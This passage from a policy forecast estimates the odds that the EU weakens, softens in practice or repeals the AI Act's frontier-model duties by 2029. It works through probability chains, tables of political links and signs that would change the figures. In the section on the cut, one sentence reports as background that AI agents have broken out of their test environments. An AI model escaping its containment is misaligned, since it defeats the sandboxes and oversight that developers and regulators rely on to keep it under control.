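| The People's Party backs the cut and finds a majority | 45–70% | 57.5% | 5.5–8.5% |
| The Council agrees | 50–75% | 62.5% | 5.6–8.4% |
| The law passes in time | 75–90% | 82.5% | 6.4–7.6% |

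Multiplying the midpoints gives the central estimate:

0.675 × 0.35 × 0.575 × 0.625 × 0.825 = 0.070, or 7 per cent

The five lowest figures give 2 per cent and the five highest 17 per cent.

**The proposal.** Digital law is on the deep-cleaning list for 2027, the Commission has already reopened the AI Act once, and critics such as Raposo want a more thorough revision. Last time, the Commission took only two months to go from asking for evidence, on 16 September 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission launches work on its future ‘omnibus’ legislation to simplify digital*), to proposing the law. The main reason to doubt that it will propose another revision is that legislators have only just finished amending the Act, and companies have asked for stable rules as well as lighter ones.

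The **cut** is the link that affects the result most. The first omnibus left the model chapter alone, although company heads had asked for a two-year pause on it. Since then, AI agents have broken out of their test environments and the Commission has begun questioning developers. These facts make a cut less likely, but a bill to replace the outdated computing threshold would give MEPs or governments an opening to add one.

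**The People's Party.** The range adds a 25 to 40 per cent chance of a majority with the right to a 20 to 30 per cent chance of one with the Socialists and Renew. The party and the right together have enough seats to pass a first reading when attendance is good. The Socialists and Renew might accept a narrower cut, such as fewer reports, in return for something they want. Both estimates could be too high, because People's Party members such as Axel Voss might vote against any cut.

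**The Council.** Every government voted for the AI omnibus, but none has voted on cutting frontier duties. If the National Rally took office in France after the 2027 election, the estimate for this link would rise from 62.5 to 70 per cent, which would raise the final result only from 7.0 to 7.8 per cent.

The AI omnibus went from proposal to adoption in about seven months because the high-risk rules were about to start. On the data omnibus, a bill from the same package that loosens privacy rules, governments took eleven months just to agree their own position (Rudl 2026, *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*, netzpolitik.org). A bill on the frontier duties would have no similar deadline to speed it up. If it followed the slower timetable, the Commission would need to propose it by the end of 2027.

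### Softer practice

Softening the rules in practice needs no vote in the Parliament or the Council, so the conditions that make an amending law unlikely mostly don't apply. The estimate covers weakening by any of three routes.

| Route | Conditions | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code or guidelines | A new version appears (80–95%) and asks less of developers (20–40%) | 16–38% | 26% |
| Slack enforcement | By June 2029 the AI Office has neither evaluated a systemic-risk model itself nor opened a formal case, despite a serious incident | 25–45% | 35% |
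| Computing threshold | The Commission raises it and neither institution blocks the change | 20–40% | 30% |

The evidence on whether a new code would be weaker is mixed. The Commission used detailed rules to ease pressure on producers in ecolabel and ecodesign policy, and it has recently shown the same preference in chemicals policy. Sheil reports that in April 2026 the Commission dropped a long-planned revision of REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, because a major legislative change would undermine certainty for industry. It will instead make targeted simplifications through implementing and delegated acts. But a new code could easily be stricter, since the current version dates from July 2025 and researchers have since learned much more about what AI agents can do.

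Enforcement could suffer because the AI Office is small and political leaders want good relations with both Washington and the developers. But the Commission is already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, and Uuk reports that the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum in November on incidents and on the automation of AI research. The title of Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) indicates that a stronger enforcer also has support outside the Commission. A new agency could help in the long run, but setting one up would take years and might slow casework in the meantime.

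A higher threshold is plausible because developers keep using more computing power and the American laws already use 10²⁶ operations. The models it would exempt might no longer be dangerous by the standards of 2029, so this possibility adds more to the chance of the rules being weakened than to the risk of harm.

When any one of several routes is enough, the calculation starts from the chance that none of them happens:

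1 − (0.74 × 0.65 × 0.70) = 0.66, or 66 per cent

That figure is correct only if the routes are independent, and they are not. A Commission that wanted to please Washington might soften the code, leave cases unopened and raise the threshold, while one that feared an accident would probably do none of these. If the three always happened together, the chance of at least one would be no higher than that of the likeliest, 35 per cent. The actual chance lies between the two figures, and about 50 per cent is a reasonable estimate. The assumption about shared causes changes the result by 31 points, while moving the estimate for any single route across its range changes it by about ten.

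### Outright repeal

Repeal here means that the EU deletes Article 55 or the category of systemic-risk models and puts nothing comparable in its place. Replacing the duties with lighter ones, as New York did with the first RAISE Act, counts as an amending law.

| Link | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A bill comes to include repeal | 2–6% | No Commission plan mentions it, and the EU has repealed none of the main Green Deal laws |
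| The People's Party backs it and finds a majority | 25–45% | Only the right would support it, and the party is divided on frontier AI |
| The Council agrees | 20–40% | Four large or medium-sized governments could block it |
| The law passes in time | 75–90% | Same timetable as for an amending law |

The midpoints multiply to 0.3 per cent, and the range runs from under 0.1 to 1 per cent. The first link matters most, since tripling it triples the result. Differences this small are not worth arguing about, because there is a larger chance that the chain leaves something out, such as a trade settlement in which the EU accepts American federal rules as a substitute for its own. "About 1 per cent" is therefore a better summary than 0.3.

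### How the estimate can go wrong

Shared causes are also a problem for the amending-law chain, but here they have the opposite effect. Suppose there is an even chance that a serious AI incident in Europe is still in the news when legislators consider the bill. The table gives figures for the three political links with and without such an incident in the news, and each link's two figures average to the midpoint used above.

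| | Serious incident | No serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| The bill includes a cut | 20% | 50% |
| The People's Party backs it and finds a majority | 45% | 70% |
| The Council agrees | 50% | 75% |
| Result, including the other two links | 2.5% | 14.6% |

The two results average 8.6 per cent. Multiplying the midpoints gave only 7.0 per cent, which is too low because a bill that includes a cut is more likely in the quiet case, where the party and the governments are also more willing to accept it. About 9 per cent is therefore the better central estimate. Shared causes make it more likely that every condition in a chain holds, and less likely that at least one of several alternatives happens.

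A single vote can distort the figure for the People's Party. An analyst who treated the sustainability vote of November 2025 as a trend might put that figure at 90 per cent, which would raise the overall estimate from 7 per cent to 11. Another who relied on the AI vote of June 2026 might put it at 20 per cent, which would lower the overall estimate to 2.4 per cent. The two votes took place under different conditions, because the party had a deal with the centre in June but not in November.

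The largest error comes from ignoring the less visible ways to weaken the frontier duties, which are through the code, enforcement and the threshold. An analyst who followed only the legislation would put the chance of the duties reaching June 2029 intact above 90 per cent. With the other routes included, the chance is roughly 50 per cent.

A motion can also be mistaken for a sign of majority support, but the Patriots' motion against the AI deal got only 135 votes. Proposals for stricter rules need the same caution. Soares reports that in October the constitutional affairs committee backed an international AI agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Nobody has drafted that treaty, and a committee's opinion on it is weak evidence of how the full Parliament would vote on Article 55.

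### Signs that should change the estimate

The table shows how much each sign should change the figures. For an amending law, it starts from the simple 7 per cent so that readers can repeat the calculation by replacing one link.

| Sign | What to change |
|---|---|
| The fitness check report criticises the computing threshold or the duties in Article 55 | Raise the chance that a bill includes a cut from 35 to 55 per cent; an amending law goes from 7 to 11 per cent |
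| The Commission asks for evidence for another AI Act bill | Raise the chance of a proposal to 95 per cent; an amending law goes to 10 per cent |
| Fifteen or more People's Party members vote against their group on AI safety | Lower the party's link to 45 per cent; an amending law falls to 5.5 per cent |
| A serious incident in Europe involves a systemic-risk model | Lower an amending law to 2.5 per cent, and lower slack enforcement too |
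| A draft code drops a kind of test, or lets developers decide more often whether to use outside evaluators | Raise the code route from 26 to at least 60 per cent |
| The AI Office evaluates a model itself or opens a formal case by the end of 2027 | Lower slack enforcement from 35 to 15 per cent |
| A trade statement with the United States mentions how the EU will apply the AI Act | Raise slack enforcement to at least 50 per cent |
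| The Commission publishes a draft delegated act with a higher threshold | Raise the threshold route to 90 per cent, since a delegated act is hard to block |

Some events deserve less weight than they will get. A speech calling for the AI Act to be scrapped should not change the estimates unless the speaker's party can make the Commission propose a bill or can decide a vote in the Council. The French result should move the estimate for an amending law by about one percentage point, and only once a new government has ministers voting in Brussels. If the Commission has not proposed a bill amending the AI Act by September 2028, that estimate should fall to about 1 per cent, because even a bill passed as quickly as the AI omnibus, which took seven months, would barely be finished before the Parliament stops voting.
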